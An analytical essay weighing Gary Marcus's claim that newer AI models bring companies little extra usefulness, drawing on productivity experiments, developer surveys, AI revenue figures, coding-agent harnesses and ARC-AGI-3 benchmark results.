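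This is good evidence that better models made one kind of worker more productive. But the gain from one model to the next was much smaller than the gain from using AI at all. By Merali's estimate, a model trained with about a tenth of the compute gave translators 73 per cent of the benefit of the largest one. Translation is also unusually well suited to language models. The experiment did not test the comparison that Marcus made, because its largest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

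In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) studied more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks that took about 26 minutes, such as correcting a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should open a factory in Greece. They earned $15, or $30 if an experienced professional rated the work at least 5 out of 7. Merali's main result is that each year of progress in models cut the time people needed by 8 per cent.

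Even at face value, this hardly contradicts Marcus, since few managers would call a tool "a lot more useful" for saving two minutes in every 26. The calculation also has a serious flaw. Merali compared people's times with their models' release dates, counted in months from November 2022, and gave people without AI a date of zero. Suppose people without AI took 30 minutes and everyone with a model took 25, whichever model it was. The newer models would be no better than the older ones, but a line drawn through the results would still slope downwards because the slowest group is at the early end.

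Merali also reports that, among people who had a model, ten times the compute was associated with about 6 per cent less time, but the plausible range extends from roughly 16 per cent less to 6 per cent more. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the bigger models saved any time.

Using any model clearly helped compared with using none. Merali estimates that AI raised earnings per minute by 81 per cent, which is probably too high. He divides the gain by $0.69, an estimate for one reference group, but people without AI averaged $0.98. Measured against that average, the rise is closer to 50 per cent, which is still large.

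The results on quality come closest to Marcus's remark. For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali had graders mark answers that the models wrote alone. The scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged about 3.5. People with AI averaged about 4.35, whether their model was weak or strong, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

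So the models got better at the task itself, as a benchmark would have shown, but their users did not produce better work. This is almost exactly the pattern Marcus described. The stronger models could have helped their users more. Someone who handed in the best model's answer unchanged would probably have earned the bonus, but most participants were unwilling to let the model do more of the job, or could not tell that its draft was better than their revision.

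A company might do better than these participants, because it has months to learn and can tell its staff how to use a tool. Merali recruited most of his participants online, and they had only a plain chat window, without the tools that commercial products offer. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI raised total earnings by 34 cents a minute, compared with $1.58 on tasks that required only analysis and writing. A product that could open the spreadsheet itself might have narrowed that gap.

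### Software after August 2025

Marcus made his remark about "2025 models" in August, with more than four months of the year left. Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released late in 2025, felt like "an inflection point". He thought the models were only incrementally better, but that the improvement was enough to make many harder coding problems feasible. If he is right, a model can become much more useful without a dramatic jump in its scores, and Marcus's remark could have been true when he made it but no longer true by December.

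METR had started a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It reported the results in February (METR, 2026). The ten returning developers now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include no effect, but the first trial had found a 19 per cent slowdown among mostly similar developers, so the change is in the direction one would expect if the models had become more useful.

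METR had little trust in these numbers because the developers had grown reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without it, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back certain jobs for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the jobs on which AI helps most, and METR concluded that the real savings were probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

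*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found savings of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the task and the developer. One estimate, adjusted in a way that deliberately favoured high savings, was 20 per cent. Even that is far below the tenfold gains commonly claimed by then. Agents such as Claude Code also spread during the trial, and it is a separate question how much of the savings came from the models and how much, as Marcus argues, from the software around them.

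METR (2026) put the question directly to 349 technical workers in a survey from February to April. Three of its four key questions asked how much more value they produced with AI, and one asked how much faster they worked. The answers can differ because people may use AI to speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing. For example, a researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in an hour, but may not have needed one. The median estimate was that AI had made respondents' work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The median estimate for speed was higher, at three times.

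Going from 1.3 to 2 means each worker's output rose by about half in a year, and a company that gained that much would surely call the newer models a lot more useful. But the programmers in the first trial got this kind of estimate badly wrong. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Respondents were also judging March 2025 from memory a year later, when the older tools may have seemed worse than they had at the time.

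In Nolan's article for Fortune, developers at large technology companies described a year-long shift towards having AI write their code. Spotify, whose best developers had stopped writing code by hand, credited its new way of working with more than 50 new features in 2025. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said he had written no code for over two months, and Anthropic said AI generated 70 to 90 per cent of its code. Spotify's account deserves more weight because Anthropic, unlike Spotify, sells Claude Code. Neither account includes how much more the company earned as a result.

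Newport heard the same thing when he surveyed more than 300 software developers that winter. He recalls in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that most had gone from writing their own code to instructing agents. One senior engineer in Silicon Valley, a former sceptic, told him in January that a week's work now took two days. The engineer was describing a large gain in usefulness, and Newport, who had doubted in an earlier article that AI would get much better, reported it matter-of-factly.

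Months later the engineer wrote again. Features he had produced with Claude Code had twice crashed his company's product, and his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened a third time. The code looked reasonable but contained hard-to-spot bugs. He said it was easy to skip a careful review because code you didn't write is hard to understand. He had gone back to programming mostly by hand, using AI for narrow or annoying jobs such as writing tests. Newport says he increasingly hears similar complaints from others in the industry.

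The developers who commented on Newport's post disagreed. One worked on a large, messy system for reinsurance contracts and had to redo most of the work he had given to an agent. Another had used Claude Code since the start of the year on new projects, some of which were bringing in revenue, and had a second AI tool check the first one's work. Much of the disagreement about AI in software may come from whether people work on large existing systems or new projects. The programmers in METR's first trial also worked on large, old projects, where a mistake can break something that the model has never seen. Such systems are common in established companies, so a start-up's experience with AI may differ greatly from theirs.

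### Most other companies

Newport draws a wider conclusion from the engineer's story. He argues that almost every AI "breakthrough" since the summer of 2025 has been in computer code or mathematics, and that even software companies are struggling to use AI in a way that will last. A handful of letters is too little evidence for the second point, but the first is a fair objection to generalising from programmers to accountants.

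Newport's New Yorker column of December 2025 took up the same issue. It opened with Altman's prediction that in 2025 the first AI agents might join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had promised that ChatGPT would fill in online forms and book restaurants. Both forecasts were about usefulness in Marcus's sense, and both came from the company with the most to gain from them. Newport judged that they had not come true, at least outside programming.

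According to the newsletter writer rkto, economists surveyed 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in February 2026. About 90 per cent of firms reported that AI had had no measurable effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A company that has seen no effect from any model is unlikely to call the latest one much more useful.

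The three-year period includes a long stretch when the models were much weaker, so the total could easily hide a recent improvement. The executives who used AI did so for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and a quarter of all the executives did not use it at work at all. Even a good tool can't do much for productivity if people barely use it, but they may barely use it because they don't find it useful. rkto also cites a ManpowerGroup survey of workers in 19 countries, in which regular use of AI rose by 13 per cent while confidence in its usefulness fell by 18 per cent.

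OpenAI's explanation, which Simo gave in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, was that models were "capable of far more than how most people experience them". Simo ran OpenAI's applications business, and a seller would naturally rather blame the way people use a product than the product. But the claim agrees with Merali's experiment, in which people held back the strongest models. Simo also in effect concedes Marcus's point, since a company doesn't profit from abilities that nobody uses.

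### AI companies as their own customers

The most detailed comparisons of newer with older models come from companies that sell them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, covers the company's use of agents in its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share the agents finished without human help rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

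This is the kind of statement Marcus had not been hearing, and it includes numbers. But OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they had learned to stop assigning tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would have risen even if the models had not improved. The mix of tasks matters a lot because, between August and October, the agents succeeded on 79 per cent of the tasks that involved watching a training run for problems but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

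OpenAI also asked 101 people what the agents were worth to them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the answer is best taken as a sign of enthusiasm. In interviews, staff complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor judgement in research. The Rundown AI also noted that an earlier set of OpenAI's figures left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In that set, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

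Anthropic reports an even steeper rise. It estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. These figures warrant caution because Anthropic sells Claude and because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

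Even if these figures are accurate, few companies resemble an AI laboratory. The laboratories' staff know the models better than anyone, much of their work is code, and they can use a new model before it goes on sale. They also have unusual budgets. In October OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A company paying list prices for that much AI would spend more than half a million dollars per person over 220 working days, so even a very capable agent might not be worth the money to an insurance office.

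### The fifty-billion-dollar market

Company spending is another kind of evidence, and Marcus gave a figure for it. When Newport asked about the coming years, Marcus told him that generative AI was a fifty-billion-dollar market, or "maybe a hundred". The article doesn't specify a year or define the market. If chips count, the forecast was already too low when Marcus made it, because Nvidia's data-centre business alone sold about $115 billion worth of equipment in the financial year that ended in January 2025. He presumably meant sales of AI models and of products built on them.

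On that definition, he expected very little growth. Zitron's figure of $35 billion in AI revenue for seven large technology companies covered eighteen months, or about $23 billion a year. The seven did not include OpenAI, which was then taking in more than $10 billion a year, or Anthropic, at about $5 billion. Some of this money is counted twice, because OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing. Even so, the industry was probably well over halfway to $50 billion.

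It passed that mark quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had risen above $20 billion in 2025. In April Anthropic announced that its own had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The companies reported these figures themselves, and annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it overstates what a fast-growing company sold over the past year. Still, the two companies together had reached Marcus's lower number within about eight months. If Google, Microsoft and other sellers of AI products are included, his upper number looks low too.

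Revenue can grow without the models becoming more useful. Emily Bender, the third sceptic whom Newport consulted, told him that the effects of AI would depend on how many managers "fall for the hype", and a manager who has fallen for it pays the same price as one who has measured a gain. Newport also describes an old habit among programmers of using more and more computing power until something works, which raises costs without necessarily improving the result. Still, Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and its annualised revenue more than tripled in just over three months. Hype about AI was already intense in 2025, so it doesn't easily explain such a sudden rise. A more natural explanation is that many companies, especially in software, had found that the newer models could do work for them that the older ones could not.

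Marcus made a separate forecast about profit. In AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, from May 2025, he said that language models were very useful for coding and brainstorming, but that "nobody's going to make much money off it" because the models are expensive to run and every company has the same product. The growth in sales doesn't refute that, since customers could get most of the benefit while competition leaves the sellers with thin margins or losses.

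## Does better surrounding software count as a better model?

Many of the gains that software companies reported in 2026 came through coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, checks and repeated attempts. Marcus agrees that Claude Code is a big advance, but he credits the harness. When he asked in May 2026 whether language models were still making great leaps, he explicitly excluded such systems.

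Marcus is right that the harness matters a lot, but the models inside the harnesses also improved a lot. A company that wants its software fixed has little reason to care whether the fix came from a better model or a better harness.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file or run a program. Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the fault. The work goes roughly like this:

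1. The harness sends the model the programmer's request and a list of tools, such as searching the code, reading a file, editing a file and running a command.
2. The model writes a request to search for "delivery". The harness runs the search and returns the results, and the model then requests the files that look relevant.
3. The model writes a change to the code. The harness checks that the edit is allowed, sometimes by asking the programmer, and saves it.
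4. The model requests a run of the shop's tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right answers. The harness runs them, and one fails.
5. The harness sends back the error message. The model writes another change, and the loop continues until the tests pass or someone stops it.

The model's internal numbers stay the same throughout. It keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the harness has to send it the earlier messages every time. On a long job, these messages no longer fit in the model's input, and the harness must drop some or replace them with a summary.

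Retrying makes a large difference, even when the model stays the same. If a model fixes a fault 60 per cent of the time, and the tests catch every failure, three independent attempts will succeed 1 − 0.4³ of the time, or about 94 per cent. A better model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would reach 1 − 0.2³, or about 99 per cent, with the same software. Real attempts aren't independent and real tests miss bugs, so the true gains are smaller. But the example shows that it is hard to divide the credit between the model and the software, because the better model halves the failures in a single attempt and cuts them to an eighth with three.

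Outsiders got a close look at one harness in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. AlphaSignal's *Anthropic's 512K Line Code Leak Reveals AI Engineering's Future* describes its memory systems, feature switches, and logic for coordinating several agents. The leak showed that Claude Code did much more than pass commands to a powerful model, which was all many people had thought it did.

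### What Marcus said in 2026

In February, Marcus dismissed Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening" as hype without data. The essay reportedly had more than 80 million views. In it, Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, wrote that AI had crossed an important threshold and that one of the newest models had something that felt "like judgment". He urged people to start using AI tools so that they would understand what was coming.

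The other was an essay in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. Marcus published a short reply in the same journal with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour in Milan. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that companies increasingly train models on material resembling the tests. They also warn that the same output can come from very different processes. For instance, when people and models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but the models, unlike the people, stayed confident when the evidence was thin.

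The reply is convincing on that point, since a set of high scores can't by itself establish general intelligence. Its argument about mathematics has held up less well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's solutions to open problems partly because some of those problems were obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis, which AI solved in November, is not.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also listed models' dependence on "human scaffolding" as a weakness. Marcus later praised one example of scaffolding, Claude Code, as the "single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", though he still thought it far from perfect. He made the claim in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, which Grande AI Hub Digest's *Gary Marcus Calls Claude Code the Biggest AI Advance Since LLMs* (2026) dates to 11 April. Two months after attacking Shumer's essay, he had accepted a good part of what enthusiasts were saying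 about coding but disagreed with them about the cause.

On 12 May, Marcus responded to someone who thought that Anthropic's Mythos was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the post, which a Chinese site collected under the title *当上一次通用大模型彻底碾压所有前代模型是什么时候* (Marcus, 2026), he asked when a general-purpose language model last "completely blew away all competing prior models". He excluded "hybrid systems like Claude Code with special purpose symbolic harnesses". He suggested that the last such leap was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and implied that there had since been only "incremental change with no real moat", meaning no advantage that rivals can't easily copy.

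Three days later, someone posted that Mythos had done extremely well on the ExploitBench benchmark. On 17 May Marcus (2026) replied, fairly, that this was a test of one specialised field. He added that Mythos, like Claude Code, was "probably neurosymbolic", and counted the result as a victory. This makes his question of 12 May very hard to answer. If Mythos is a hybrid system, his exclusion rules it out, so none of its results could count as a leap by a language model, however impressive. Most leading models now come with tools of some kind, so before the results are in, he needs to state a rule for which ones to exclude.

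In August OpenAI presented the mathematical results of its new model Astra. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus called it "amazing" but accused its admirers of committing the fallacy of composition by assuming that a system great at one kind of problem must be great at all of them. He repeated his point from 2025 that mathematics and code are special because their answers are easy to check, and he credited the checking to symbolic tools, which can't check a military strategy in the same way.

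Marcus was most positive in September, when OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance and called its ability to build symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games "extraordinarily vindicating". He wanted to know how robust that ability was, and expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

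By November he was writing mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), dated 13 November, he returned to his argument that the companies are too alike for any to keep a lead or make much profit. He still found the systems poor at following instructions, though he acknowledged an argument that they were improving. He thought they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Three days later, as technology shares fell, he repeated in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026) that the companies "still lack a technical moat".

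### Does the credit belong to the symbols?

Marcus has long recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. He argues that language models are too erratic to be trusted with patterns that have to be exactly right. According to Marcus, Anthropic's engineers therefore put classical, rule-based code at the centre of Claude Code, in a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points. On X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic.

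The leak shows that the rules exist, but not how much they contribute. A payroll program may also have hundreds of if-then branches, and few people would call it an advance in AI. If wrapping any ordinary program around a neural network makes the whole system neurosymbolic, then almost every AI product would qualify, and the term wouldn't explain why one system is better than another.

Marcus has a better argument about the tools themselves. A programming language follows exact rules, so when a model runs code, a traditional symbolic program does part of the computation. *A Technical Analysis for AI/ML Practitioners* makes the same point about systems that work for hours, in which the network proposes something and a test or type checker accepts or rejects it. The experiment by Koplow and colleagues strongly supports this, because GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always failed on the longest formulas until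 it could run code. But the model also had to write the right code, which a weaker model might not have managed.

Some critics thought Marcus saw the AI companies' use of harnesses as a failure. Marcus denied this, and his enthusiasm for Claude Code supports his denial. He disagrees with the companies about what caused the progress.

The usual reply is that the same harness does better with a newer model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a customer who put the model into the existing harness of the coding agent Devin and found that it improved testing "right out of the box". This is the right kind of comparison, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI picked the quotation and the customer used a private benchmark. OpenAI also updated the harness of its own coding agent, Codex, at the launch. It then advertised tasks finished 1.9 times as fast, a figure that reflects both the new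 model and the updated harness.

The timing is some further evidence that the model itself improved. Willison dates the change in coding agents to November 2025, when they went from "often-work to mostly-work". Claude Opus 4.5 came out that month, while Claude Code was already in wide use. If the harness alone had been responsible, the improvement should have come with a new harness. But Anthropic was updating Claude Code all the time, so the timing doesn't settle the question.

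Training also blurs the boundary between the model and its harness. Companies train their models to call tools, read error messages and resume a long job from a summary. So some of what looks like the harness's contribution is a skill of the model, which an older model in the same harness wouldn't have.

### ARC-AGI-3

To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, a tester has to change the model while keeping the harness fixed, and then do the reverse. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to this. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people, not just on how many games it wins, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48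 per cent on the public games.

At the launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50 per cent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize had used a plain harness so that it could compare the models fairly.

In July OpenAI objected that this harness handicapped its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3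 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. From September it published scores from both the standard setup and an adapted one, which it calls the Provider Adapter. The adapted setup preserves a model's reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had done. The table shows how OpenAI's models scored on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The figures for the two older models come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and OpenAI's July article, and those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last row comes from an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

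| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard column is the best evidence that the models themselves improved, because the score rose by about 70 points in six months while the harness stayed nearly the same. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize did rewrite its prompt, after noticing that GPT and Gemini models were returning a move without writing out their reasoning. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent after that rewrite, so the new prompt can't explain the much larger rise that followed.

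The last row shows that, with the same model, the harness in the adapted setup added another 29.7 points. How much credit the model and the harness each deserve depends on which change comes first, so these results don't establish a 70–30 split. Nobody has published full results for the March models in the adapted setup, and a better harness might have helped them a lot. Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models* mentions a custom harness from Duke University that took Claude from 0.25 to 97.1 per cent, but this was on a single game, and the harness may have been built with that game in mind. The adapted setup also couldn't have added more than 29.7 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, because the scale ends at 100.

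ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show that the contributions of the model and the harness depend on each other. On the standard setup, the model scored 17.5 per cent when it reasoned briefly and 62.7 per cent when it reasoned as long as it could. On the adapted setup, it scored 98.0 and 98.6 per cent. The change of harness added about 80 points at low effort and 36 at maximum effort, apparently because a model that remembers its earlier conclusions doesn't have to think hard before every move.

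These results don't fit Marcus's explanation well, because the adapted setup contains no rules for playing the games. It gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, which improves its memory but adds no symbolic intelligence. Marcus could instead cite Astra's notes as support. ARC Prize found that the model invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict the guards' movements.

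Marcus is entitled to some satisfaction here, but he had argued that neural networks would need symbolic machinery added to them, and this model produced the shorthand itself. That suggests a network can learn to use symbols when the task calls for them, though Marcus is right that nobody yet knows how reliably it does so elsewhere.

Clever software can also make up for a weaker model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. Entries had to run offline, so the team couldn't use the leading commercial models. According to ARC Prize, an earlier entry of theirs used a small open model that played by writing and running Python. The contest may have used different games, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The result still supports Marcus better than the leaked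 code does, because the model could hardly have reached it alone.

None of this shows whether OpenAI trained its models on similar games. Such training could raise the scores without making the models better at much else. ARC Prize warns that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world, and it does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI.

### Old models and rival models

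Marcus's question in May mixes two comparisons, one with "prior" models and one with "competing" models from other companies. His example compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but his conclusion about moats is about rivals. If three companies all made their models twice as good in a year, each new model would be much better than the company's old one, but no company would gain on the others.

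Marcus has predicted since 2023 that nobody would keep much of a lead and that prices would fall, which is roughly what happened in 2026. In April, *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) judged GPT-5.5 better than every other model at some tasks, after OpenAI's coding models had lagged for about six months. By November the leading models were close together. Mowshowitz reports that Epoch AI's index put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2, and that the top scores were similar on most of OpenAI's own charts, though OpenAI's models reached them at a much lower price.

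GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 per cent on the standard setup doesn't support "incremental change". The best earlier score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 30.16 per cent, by Claude Opus 5 in July, and OpenAI's own previous model had scored 7.8. On this test, at least, Astra far outscored both its predecessor and its rivals, less than four months after Marcus asked when a new model had last done that. The lead was brief, since within six weeks Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46 per cent, against GPT-6's 99.95. A reader of Marcus's post also pointed out that Artificial Analysis had placed Astra below Claude Fable 5.1 on most benchmarks.

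Even the ranking of rival models can depend on the harness. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't specify the setup but presumably uses the adapted one. In that list, Fable is slightly behind, with 97.72 per cent to Astra's 100.

### What a company buys

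In August 2025 Marcus was talking about usefulness to companies, and he made no exception for agents. A company that pays for Claude Code gets both the model and the software around it. If the company's programmers finish more work than they did a year earlier, the product has become more useful, whichever part improved.

Leaving out hybrid systems would therefore narrow the August claim considerably, because the strongest evidence that newer models are more useful comes from coding agents. It may well be true that companies get little more from newer models outside such systems, but that claim would be much less interesting, because it ignores how the models are meant to be used.

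Marcus didn't present his May question as a restatement of the August remark, so it would be unfair to accuse him of quietly changing his standard. He was asking about technical leaps, and for that purpose it is reasonable to look at the model separately. He could also point out that he had referred to "2025 models", and that a company may credit a new model with an improvement that came from the harness. To find out, the company would have to run last year's model in this year's harness, which few companies have any reason to do, except perhaps to save money.

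Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, also gave Marcus some new support. Mowshowitz found that most of the feedback was negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted, and OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with". A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), says that Theo Browne, an early tester, called it OpenAI's worst model release ever, although he also thought that its code had improved markedly and that it caught problems other models missed. Matt Shumer, another early tester, whose essay Marcus had attacked in February, found it basically unusable and didn't want to waste another word on reviewing it.
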